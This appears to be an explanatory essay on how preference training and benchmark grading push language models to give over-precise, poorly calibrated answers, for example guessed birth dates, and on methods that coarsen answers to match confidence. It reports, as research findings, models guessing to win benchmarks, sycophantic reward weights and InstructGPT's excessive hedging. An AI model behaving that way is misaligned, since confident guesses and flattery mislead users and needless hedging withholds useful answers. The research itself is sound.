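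The assistant in this example becomes more precise without gaining any knowledge. Its full dates are right 40% of the time, its years are right 90% of the time, and the reward model can't tell which dates are right. If the assistant starts out giving each kind of answer half the time, 35% of its answers are wrong. After training multiplies the odds of a full date by 58, 59% are wrong. More generally, training models to win human approval has sometimes raised approval without raising correctness, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

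### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly and that nothing else about the two answers affects their rewards. It also assumes that training continues until no further improvement is possible. In practice, developers stop after a limited number of updates. Each update also changes answers to many questions, so training can't set the odds for every question separately.

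Developers also deliberately limit how far this training changes an assistant's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes versions of InstructGPT for which OpenAI mixed in further training on ordinary text, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several other tasks. The extra training moves the answers back towards the way people write in general, regardless of what the raters preferred.

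Errors in the reward model could make the effect smaller or larger. OpenAI's reward models predicted about 72% of the choices made by the labelers who supplied their training data, and about 70% of other labelers' choices. Those are good results, since two labelers agreed only about 73% of the time, but a reward model this accurate could still score something as narrow as the precision of dates wrongly. Reward models also tend to exaggerate some of the preferences in their labels.

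The effect also depends on the starting model. If it gives the full date only once in 100 answers, multiplying the odds by 58 raises the share to about 37%, so most answers would still lack the full date. If it never gives the year alone, training on a preference for coarse answers has no such answers to reinforce.

A weak penalty can even reverse the expected effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh a difference in average reward. Suppose every full date scores 0.41. Most year-only answers score 0, but one in 100 scores 1, perhaps because it explains unusually well why the day is uncertain. With β at 1, training favours full dates by about 1.5 to 1. With β at 0.1, it favours year-only answers by almost 4 to 1, because the odds of an answer that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0, rise by a factor of about 22,000.

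So the 58-to-1 figure shows how strongly RLHF could amplify a preference, and is a poor forecast of what any particular assistant will do.

### The cannonball and the pumpkin

An example from InstructGPT suggests that raters can also make an assistant less likely to commit to an answer. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT and GPT-3, the model they had started from, what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 confidently gave an absurd answer in which the pumpkin was a strong magnet. InstructGPT said there was no way to predict the result accurately. It listed factors that might matter, such as the density of the cannonball, and said the pumpkin might break, fall over, crack or be obliterated. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely just explode.

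The researchers suspected that the model hedged too much partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit what one doesn't know. Labelers may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it or count how often the model hedged too much.

The pumpkin answer hedges, but it is also long and much less precise than "explode", since "break, fall over, crack or be obliterated" covers nearly everything that could happen to the pumpkin. Labelers who rewarded answers like this could have liked the caution, the coverage or the length.

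Some of InstructGPT's caution was useful. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they weren't certain, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently. InstructGPT also made up facts less often in tasks such as summarising a given text.

In later preference datasets, raters have mostly marked hedging down, whereas OpenAI had earlier told its labelers to do the opposite. The same training method can therefore make an assistant hedge more or less, depending on how raters judge hedging.

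### Confidence before and after training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration, or how well its confidence matched its accuracy, on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and calibration was worse afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints this result. The possible answers were A, B, C and D, so the model could not be more or less precise.

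Calibration still matters for precision, because a model can't choose a sensible level of detail without some indication of how reliable each level is. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers the same birth-date question 50 times. If 20 answers give the same day and 45 give the same year, the model probably has about a 40% chance of being right about the day and a 90% chance for the year. At those odds the year is usually the better answer. If training makes the model give the same full date 45 times without teaching it anything new, the sign that the day is doubtful disappears.

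In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the share in the largest group. Across more than 650 experiments on trivia and maths, nearly all the base models (models with pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. Many of the versions trained to follow instructions were not, and they were typically overconfident.

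The most useful comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The first had only pretraining, the second was also trained to imitate example answers, and the third was then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference labels without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that preference training caused most of the miscalibration, at least in this model. It doesn't show that human raters were responsible, because DPO labels can also come from AI models.

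Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. Pretraining penalises a model for giving too much probability to the wrong text. A model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right only 60% of the time could reduce its penalty by becoming less confident, so pretraining tends to correct the mismatch. Training to maximise a reward has no built-in correction of this kind. Suppose a base model gives one date 60% of the time and another 40%, and the reward model scores the first 0.41 higher for reasons unrelated to its truth. With β at 0.1, the trained model would give the first date about 99% of the time, although that date would be no more likely to be right.

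Two other studies provide similar evidence. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), DPO produced the worst calibration of the methods compared. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, with its RLHF-trained chat version. The chat version's answers depended more on the wording of the question.

The chat format may cause some of the apparent damage. Researchers usually test a base model by having it continue a text, but test an assistant in a conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-trained models only in the chat format, so they couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such models are significantly more confident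 in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. A fair comparison would therefore use the same format before and after training.

### Are wrong answers too precise?

Researchers can compare answers by grain instead of confidence using Granuscore, a measure of grain in ordinary text that Ellinger and colleagues introduced in 2026. It uses a model that places general concepts near the centre of a mathematical space and specific ones further out. Granuscore scores the people, places and things that a text mentions and averages the results on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower scores mean finer grain. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and replacing the city with "the United States" raises the score to 55. When the researchers tested Granuscore on pairs of answers to the same question, it ordered 89% of the pairs correctly.

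They then applied it to 16,689 questions from four benchmarks, using answers from five models: three sizes of Qwen3, OLMo 3 7B and DeepSeek V3.2. They tested one of the Qwen models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which makes six sets of answers. These were the average scores:

| | Model was correct | Model was wrong | Model didn't attempt an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
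| Reference answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Model's answer | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |

Relative to what the questions required, models' wrong answers were coarser than their correct ones. The wrong answers were 3.6 points finer in absolute terms, as one would expect if models guess at details they don't know, but the reference answers to those questions were 13.6 points finer than the reference answers to questions the models got right. The gap between the fineness of an answer and that of its reference answer predicted failure only moderately well, with a score of 0.62 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

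Ellinger and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models match the level of detail in the question instead of adjusting their detail to their confidence. On average, the models' attempted answers scored within 0.6 points of the questions, which fits this interpretation. However, a model that repeats the question's wording would automatically get a similar score. The comparison also groups different questions by outcome, so it can't show whether a model would have been right by answering the same question in less detail.

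*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* tests this for dates. The researchers asked several recent models when well-known people were born and died, then cut every date down to the year. They calculated the answers' average utility, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy as given | Accuracy of the year | Utility as given | Utility of the year |
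|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 75% | −0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 84% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 83% | −0.03 | 0.30 |

For each model, more than half of the answers that had counted as wrong became correct when the researchers removed the day and month. Some of those dates may already have been right, because the researchers marked a date wrong if it was more exact than their reference. Still, this is good evidence that current models, at least these fairly small ones, give dates too precisely when an error is about as bad as a correct full date is good.

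The same wasn't true of every kind of fact. When the questions were about where people were born and died, Gemma did best when the researchers left the cities in its answers unchanged. The researchers started with models as the developers had released them, so the results don't show which stage of training made the dates so exact.

### Guessing without biased raters

Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve raters. A base model learns to produce text like its training text, which often gives birthdays as exact dates. If a person's birthday appears many times in that text, the model will probably learn it. If it appears only once or not at all, the model can't infer it from patterns in other people's birthdays, but it can still produce a plausible date.

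"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves a lower limit on how often a base model makes factual errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

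Later training could discourage such guesses, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks encourage them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On a test like that, any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining, and developers have an incentive to build models that score well. The researchers compare the models to students who bluff in exams by writing "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn".

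Their argument is stronger for abstention than for coarse answers. Whether "September 30" scores better than "autumn" depends on how the benchmark marks "autumn". If only a full date earns credit, the model should guess one. If a coarser answer earns enough credit, it can score higher on average. Several of the ten benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and others are maths problems or programming tasks, so they leave little room for coarse answers. They could teach a model a general habit of guessing, but not directly teach it to prefer days to years.

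Kalai, Nachum and colleagues show in a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), how accuracy scores can favour the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

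The researchers also told four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how their answers would be scored. When a wrong answer lost three or nine times as many points as a correct one gained, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain every time. This suggests that expecting an ordinary exam was not the only reason the models guessed. They also overestimated how often they were right. The experiment measured whether the models answered, but not how precise their answers were.

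Developers can also use right-or-wrong marking directly as a reward in training. Suppose they give 1 for a correct full date and 0 for anything else. If the model can't tell which of its dates are right, a full date with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 on average. With β at 0.1, training raises the odds of giving a full date instead of the year by a factor of about 55, almost the same as if 60% of raters preferred full dates. If the developers also gave full credit for the year, and the year had a 90% chance of being right, the same training would favour the year by about 148 to 1.

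### Telling the causes apart

Such different causes can have effects of nearly the same size, so a high rate of exact dates is weak evidence about raters. It is more informative to compare the odds of an exact date before and after each stage of training. If pretraining is the main cause, the base model should already give too many exact dates, and preference training should change the odds little. If benchmarks or right-or-wrong rewards are the cause, the odds should depend on whether the grading accepts coarse answers.

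A developer could test the effect of raters by training two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, one with ordinary labels and the other with labels from people who had seen the correct answers. If the first copy gave more exact dates when unsure, the likely cause would be errors that the ordinary raters missed. A third copy, trained with right-or-wrong rewards, would show how much of the effect can occur without raters.

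*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) uses part of this design. It compares three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained on the same maths problems with a different method. One copy imitated correct solutions from a stronger model, and another learned from right-or-wrong rewards. Because the starting model and the problems were the same, differences in calibration are more likely to come from the training method. However, none of the copies learned from raters' preferences, and competition maths problems seldom have a useful coarse answer.

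The comparisons of GPT-4, Mistral and Llama 2 before and after preference training all measured confidence, not how specific the answers were. *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example more closely related to specificity. Before DPO, a model asked for advice on learning to code suggested learning the basics, practising a lot and reading books. After DPO, it recommended starting with small projects, gradually making them harder and asking the community for help. The second answer is more specific, but it is one of only two examples the researchers chose as illustrations, and it concerns advice, not facts.

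Researchers could measure this properly with Nakkiran and colleagues' method, because its theory lets them group answers in any way they like. They could ask the three versions of Mistral for birth dates and group the answers first by day and then by year. For people whose birth year the base model can reliably give but whose exact day it can't, they could then count how often each version gives only the year. If that share fell between the second and third versions, it would show that preference training had made the model's answers more precise than its knowledge justified.

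## How can training reward the right level of precision?

Developers can act on precision when raters label answers, when labels become a reward, when the model is retrained, or when the assistant writes an answer. The most direct evidence comes from retraining. In a study from November 2026, three fairly small models made far fewer errors about dates after learning to give only as much detail as their own repeated answers agreed on. The largest model in the study gained less and did worse on some questions. Most of these methods leave the developer to decide how much precision is worth.

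### What to ask of raters

Researchers can tell raters directly how to weigh precision against accuracy, and they have often told them to favour precision. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, note that developers of conversational systems have guided annotators to rate specific responses more highly. Some studies of factual questions have given human and AI judges similar instructions. OpenAI instead told InstructGPT's labelers to reward epistemic humility, and may have gone too far.

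Clearer instructions should help most with errors that raters notice but forgive. Most people who knew that the UN had 159 members still preferred the estimate "140 to 150" to "50 to 300", and telling raters to put truth first would probably change some of those choices.

Instructions help less with errors that raters miss. When a speaker is 40% sure of a full date and 90% sure of the year, raters who knew the truth would choose the year in 55% of comparisons, but raters who notice only a quarter of the errors would choose it in about 14%. Telling them that errors are four times as bad wouldn't change this figure, because those who notice that only the date is false already choose the year, and the rest see no error to penalize. An instruction would have to make raters check more carefully to change it.

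Showing raters evidence beside the answer could help them catch more errors, and it doesn't require assuming a trade-off weight. If they noticed three quarters of the errors instead of one quarter, they would choose the year in 41% of comparisons. That is much closer to 55%, but it would take a bigger improvement than Jain and colleagues achieved by showing crowd workers relevant quotations.

Raters could also mark correctness and detail separately instead of picking a winner. In the same example, raters who notice a quarter of the errors would mark 15% of the full dates and 2.5% of the years as wrong. A developer who had planted errors to measure the detection rate could multiply these figures by four to recover the true error rates of 60% and 10%, then apply whatever penalty seemed right. Developers can't make this correction from labels that record only the winner. Even with separate marks,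 it works only on average, and it assumes that raters miss wrong dates and wrong years equally often and never mark a true answer as wrong.

Some training methods, including Fine-Grained RLHF and Safe RLHF, model several properties of an answer separately. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) note that collecting human feedback on each property becomes impractical when there are many.

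### A reward with visible weights

Gaebler and colleagues had language models do the scoring instead. They started with the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 criteria. A language model then scored answers on the 89 criteria that mattered most in the experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores:

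r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉.

To set the initial weights, the researchers had the same model rank several answers to each prompt by how well they followed the constitution, then found the weights that best predicted the rankings. A developer can inspect and change each weight, and can constrain its sign so that a good quality never lowers the reward and a bad one never raises it.

The researchers used sycophancy to show why this is useful. They asked models to rate poems, mathematical solutions and arguments after the user claimed to like or dislike them. For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. This would not have been visible in an ordinary reward model. When the researchers penalised sycophancy and retrained three models on the highest-scoring answers, the user's opinion affected the ratings much less. The improvement extended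 to arguments, which they had left out of the training.

They also tested the effect of biased labels. Models recommended one of two jobs to a person, and the researchers altered a growing share of the preferences to favour gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the models trained with them, while the weighted criteria passed on little of it, with or without constraints on the weights' signs. One criterion covered treating people differently because of their gender, but none could express which gender should get which job, so the reward had little means of learning the stereotype. The comparison slightly favours the criteria, because the researchers also fitted the criteria's weights to unaltered rankings from other tasks, but adapted the ordinary reward models using only the job preferences.

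The criteria include accuracy, clarity and overstated certainty, which is close to calibration. But the bias experiments tested sycophancy and gender bias, not precision, and the gender result may not carry over. A reward for job recommendations can safely ignore which gender benefits, but a reward for answers that ignored precision would score "1879" and "the 19th century" the same.

Constraining the sign of the weight on specificity wouldn't work well either. A positive weight would reward guessed birthdays, and a negative one would reward answers too broad to use. A developer would need one criterion with a positive weight for useful, correct detail and another with a negative weight for false or unsupported detail. The size of the negative weight relative to the positive one would be the trade-off weight. If the developer estimated it from raters who missed most errors, it would probably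 be too low, but someone could see it and raise it.

This still requires a judge that can recognise unsupported detail. Gaebler and colleagues judged sycophancy by comparing each answer with a fresh answer to the same request without the user's opinion. A similar check might work for precision. If a model gives a different birthday for the same person each time someone asks, the date is probably unsupported.

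### What the samples have in common

In 2024, Yona and colleagues used this idea to adjust answers without any training. Their method, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), has two steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A language model reads the answers and returns the most specific one that is consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

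ChatGPT's three conflicting birthdays for Mark Bils would become "1958".

The researchers tested DRAG on PaLM 2-M, a Google model, using questions with correct answers at several levels of precision. The model was wrong about half the time when it answered normally. DRAG and letting the model say "I don't know" each cut this to between 35% and 37%. But with DRAG the model abstained on only about 7% of questions instead of 20%, and gave a correct coarse answer to about 20% instead of 5%. This suggests that when the model said "I don't know", it often knew a less precise answer.

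DRAG has no explicit trade-off weight, but the number of samples works like one. Suppose a model gives the same year 90% of the time. Five samples all agree on that year 59% of the time, but 20 samples all agree on it only 12% of the time, so a strict version of DRAG would usually discard the year after 20 samples. Sampling with more randomness has a similar effect. A developer who changes either setting for convenience also changes how much precision the assistant gives up.

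A model's samples can also agree on a wrong answer. If the model has learned the wrong birthday, it may repeat that date in every sample, and DRAG will return it in full.

### One claim at a time

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) let the developer choose an error rate instead of a number of samples. They drew 100 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and grouped the ones with the same meaning. The most common answer forms the first set, and each larger set adds the answers closest to those in the previous set. If the question is when Brexit happened and the most common answer is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent, because neighbouring years are easier to cover with a single coarser claim. GPT-4o then writes a claim for each set.

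To choose between the claims, the researchers used half of the questions, whose answers they knew, to work out how many of the 100 samples a set had to cover to reach a given accuracy. When they applied this rule to the other half, accuracy fell within the guaranteed range. The guarantee covers the average over similar questions, so any single answer can still be wrong.

It also doesn't ensure that the answers are useful. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims for different levels of confidence. When they asked it to be somewhat confident, it sensibly changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to give only the year. At the next level up, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is hard to refute but tells the reader almost nothing.

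Long answers need a different approach, because a biography may contain dozens of claims and only a few doubtful ones. In Goren and colleagues' method, the model splits each sentence into claims and rates its confidence in each. Their example, "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", contains claims about her nationality, profession and birth date. If the model's confidence in a claim is low, it writes progressively less precise versions, the last of which omits the claim, and rates those too. It keeps the most precise version whose confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 85%, and puts the text back together.

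The researchers measured how much detail survived by counting how many people or things each claim could describe. Of the 12.4 million people in the database Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London, so that claim scores

1 − ln(20,313) / ln(12,352,844) ≈ 0.39.

The claim that someone was born in England scores 0.28. The tests covered five models, using biographies and questions about other subjects. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, making them less specific improved the overall trade-off between error and retained detail by an average of 21% for the biographies and 13% for the other questions. It also worked better than instructing the model to match its detail to its confidence. With the same amount of detail retained, the error rate was lower by an average of 12 percentage points on biographies and 10 on the other questions.

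A single threshold implies a trade-off weight between precision and accuracy, but that weight varies from case to case. Suppose a model is 80% sure of a birthday and 90% sure of the year. With a threshold of 85%, it gives only the year. If a correct day is worth 1 and a correct year 0.54, giving only the year is the better choice only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3. With a penalty of 1, the full date has an expected score of 0.60, compared with 0.39 for the year. The method is therefore better suited to a developer who has promised a certain error rate than to one who wants each answer to be as useful as possible.

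*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents. For each claim, the system chooses the most precise wording that the evidence supports. The method helped on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

### Training a model on its own agreement

DRAG and its successors make the assistant do extra work for every answer. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, by Lukas Ellinger and Georg Groh, tests whether a model can learn to give the right grain at the first attempt. They asked four open models when and where prominent people were born and died, and built a separate training set for each model:

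1. The model answered each question 20 times.
2. The researchers found the finest value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported, such as a shared year among different dates.
3. They rewrote the model's own sentences to state that value and no finer detail.
4. If at least 16 answers were usable but no value had enough support, the training answer was "I don't know".

They then fine-tuned the model on these answers. A model that gave the day correctly in 40% of its samples and the year in 90% would nearly always learn to give the year, because at least 16 of 20 samples would agree on the year about 96% of the time and almost never on the day. This threshold is much easier to meet than one requiring all 20 to agree.

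The researchers chose these dates and places without using correct answers. They also added 69 to 85 examples per model about other subjects, such as who founded a company. For these they did use known answers, picking the most precise correct answer that the model consistently rated above 20 wrong ones, provided it also recognised every less precise version.

The training set for LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest model, had 89 full dates and 728 centuries. The training set for Gemma 4 31B, the largest, had 1,318 full dates and 53 centuries.

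The table shows results for people the researchers held out of training. Utility is the average value of an answer, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong one.

| Model | Date accuracy | Date utility | Place accuracy | Place utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% → 56% | −0.74 → 0.03 | 31% → 48% | −0.34 → 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% → 70% | −0.24 → 0.30 | 44% → 32% | −0.12 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% → 70% | 0.20 → 0.38 | 40% → 65% | −0.19 → 0.12 |
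| Gemma 4 31B | 50% → 63% | −0.03 → 0.16 | 59% → 61% | 0.19 → 0.17 |

Accuracy on dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points. The results for places were more mixed. Ministral gave fewer correct answers after training, but its wrong answers fell from 56% to about 6%, because it abstained on most of the questions. Gemma's small loss of utility on places could easily be due to chance.

The gains seem to come from choosing the right grain, not from the extra training itself. When Ellinger and Groh trained LFM on single answers rewritten at their original grain, it became slightly less accurate. On three other sets of questions, all four models were more likely to make their answers coarser where the original model had been less confident, so they didn't just become vaguer everywhere.

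Simply cutting all of Gemma's full dates down to the year would have worked better than training, with a utility of 0.30 compared with 0.16. For the three smaller models, training scored higher than any fixed level of detail, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. On places, Gemma did best when the researchers told it to give a broader answer if it was unsure of the details, which raised its utility from 0.19 to 0.33.

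Gemma's repeated answers could agree and still be wrong. All 20 samples gave the chemist Harold Urey's birth year as 1898 instead of 1893, so the method treated 1898 as reliable and the trained model gave that answer. Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring 16 matching answers may have encouraged models to answer when they should have abstained, but didn't test this by retraining with a different threshold.

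### "Preferred" by a rule

The researchers also asked 2,654 questions of kinds that they had left out of the training, about authors, spouses, owners and record labels. They compared each model's answers before and after training, leaving out the pairs they couldn't resolve:

| Model | Accuracy | Trained answer preferred | Original answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 7% → 38% | 46% | 4% |
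| Ministral 3 3B | 12% → 36% | 32% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20% → 53% | 39% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25% → 36% | 14% | 47% |

"Preferred" here means ranked higher by the researchers' fixed rule, which places abstentions above errors and more precise correct answers above less precise ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judged which answers were correct and which were more precise. Human annotators checked samples of those judgments, but nobody asked them which answer they would rather receive.

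Training made Gemma more accurate, but this rule still favoured the original model. Gemma abstained on about half of these questions before training and on only 3% afterwards. In 916 of the 1,103 pairs where the rule favoured the original answer, the original model had abstained and the trained model had answered wrongly. Someone who considered a wrong answer no worse than an abstention would have preferred the trained model.

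The results for places depend even more on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, training lowered the average score for places in all four models, because they gave up more correct detail than they gained. Ellinger and Groh also assumed a penalty of 1 when choosing their settings. They compared several agreement thresholds on separate data, and the one they chose, 80%, gave the highest average utility, although 70% and 90% did almost as well. They used LFM's results to choose how heavily to count the "I don't know" examples. Ignoring those examples made LFM more accurate about dates but lowered its utility, because it guessed more. A developer who would set a much higher or lower penalty should repeat these comparisons before using the same settings.

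### Would people vote for the coarser answer?

Users may prefer an assistant that guesses. Suppose a retrained assistant replaces a doubtful full date with the year in one answer out of ten and otherwise answers as before. If users notice a quarter of the errors, they will choose the year in about 14% of the comparisons where the answers differ. The retrained assistant's win rate against the original would be about 46%, and a developer who relied on votes might reject it even though its answers were better.

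The same votes could also undo the training. If the retrained assistant gave the full date only 2% of the time and 60% of raters chose full dates, RLHF on their labels could raise that rate to about 54%, with the penalty for departing from the starting model set at 0.1. Ellinger and Groh fine-tuned finished models and did no preference training afterwards, so they didn't test whether the new behavior would survive it.

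Goren and colleagues compared ordinary long answers with versions in which their method had made the doubtful claims less specific. Human and AI judges generally preferred the less specific versions, though how strongly depended on which model had written the answers. This is the most direct test of the objection so far, and the result goes against the prediction that people will always choose the more precise answer.

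Less precise answers may not be as acceptable when the answer is short. If a biography gives only the year of a minor event, few readers would miss the day, because the biography still tells them a great deal. Someone who asks for a birthday and gets only the year will notice. People readily accepted ranges in sports forecasts, but a user may reasonably expect an assistant to know a birthday.

An assistant could avoid some of this conflict by giving both a general and a precise answer, for example "He was born in 1958. The date I have is 22 March, but check it before you use it." Adding a range to a best guess usually made sports advice slightly more persuasive, but the warning in this example might put users off, as "I am not sure" did.

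Developers also shouldn't dismiss every vote against a coarse answer as a mistake. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* warns that coarsening claims could make a weak system look trustworthy just by making it vague, and recommends reporting both how much detail a system keeps and how well the evidence supports its claims. A user who rejects "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate" has noticed vagueness that an accuracy measure would miss.
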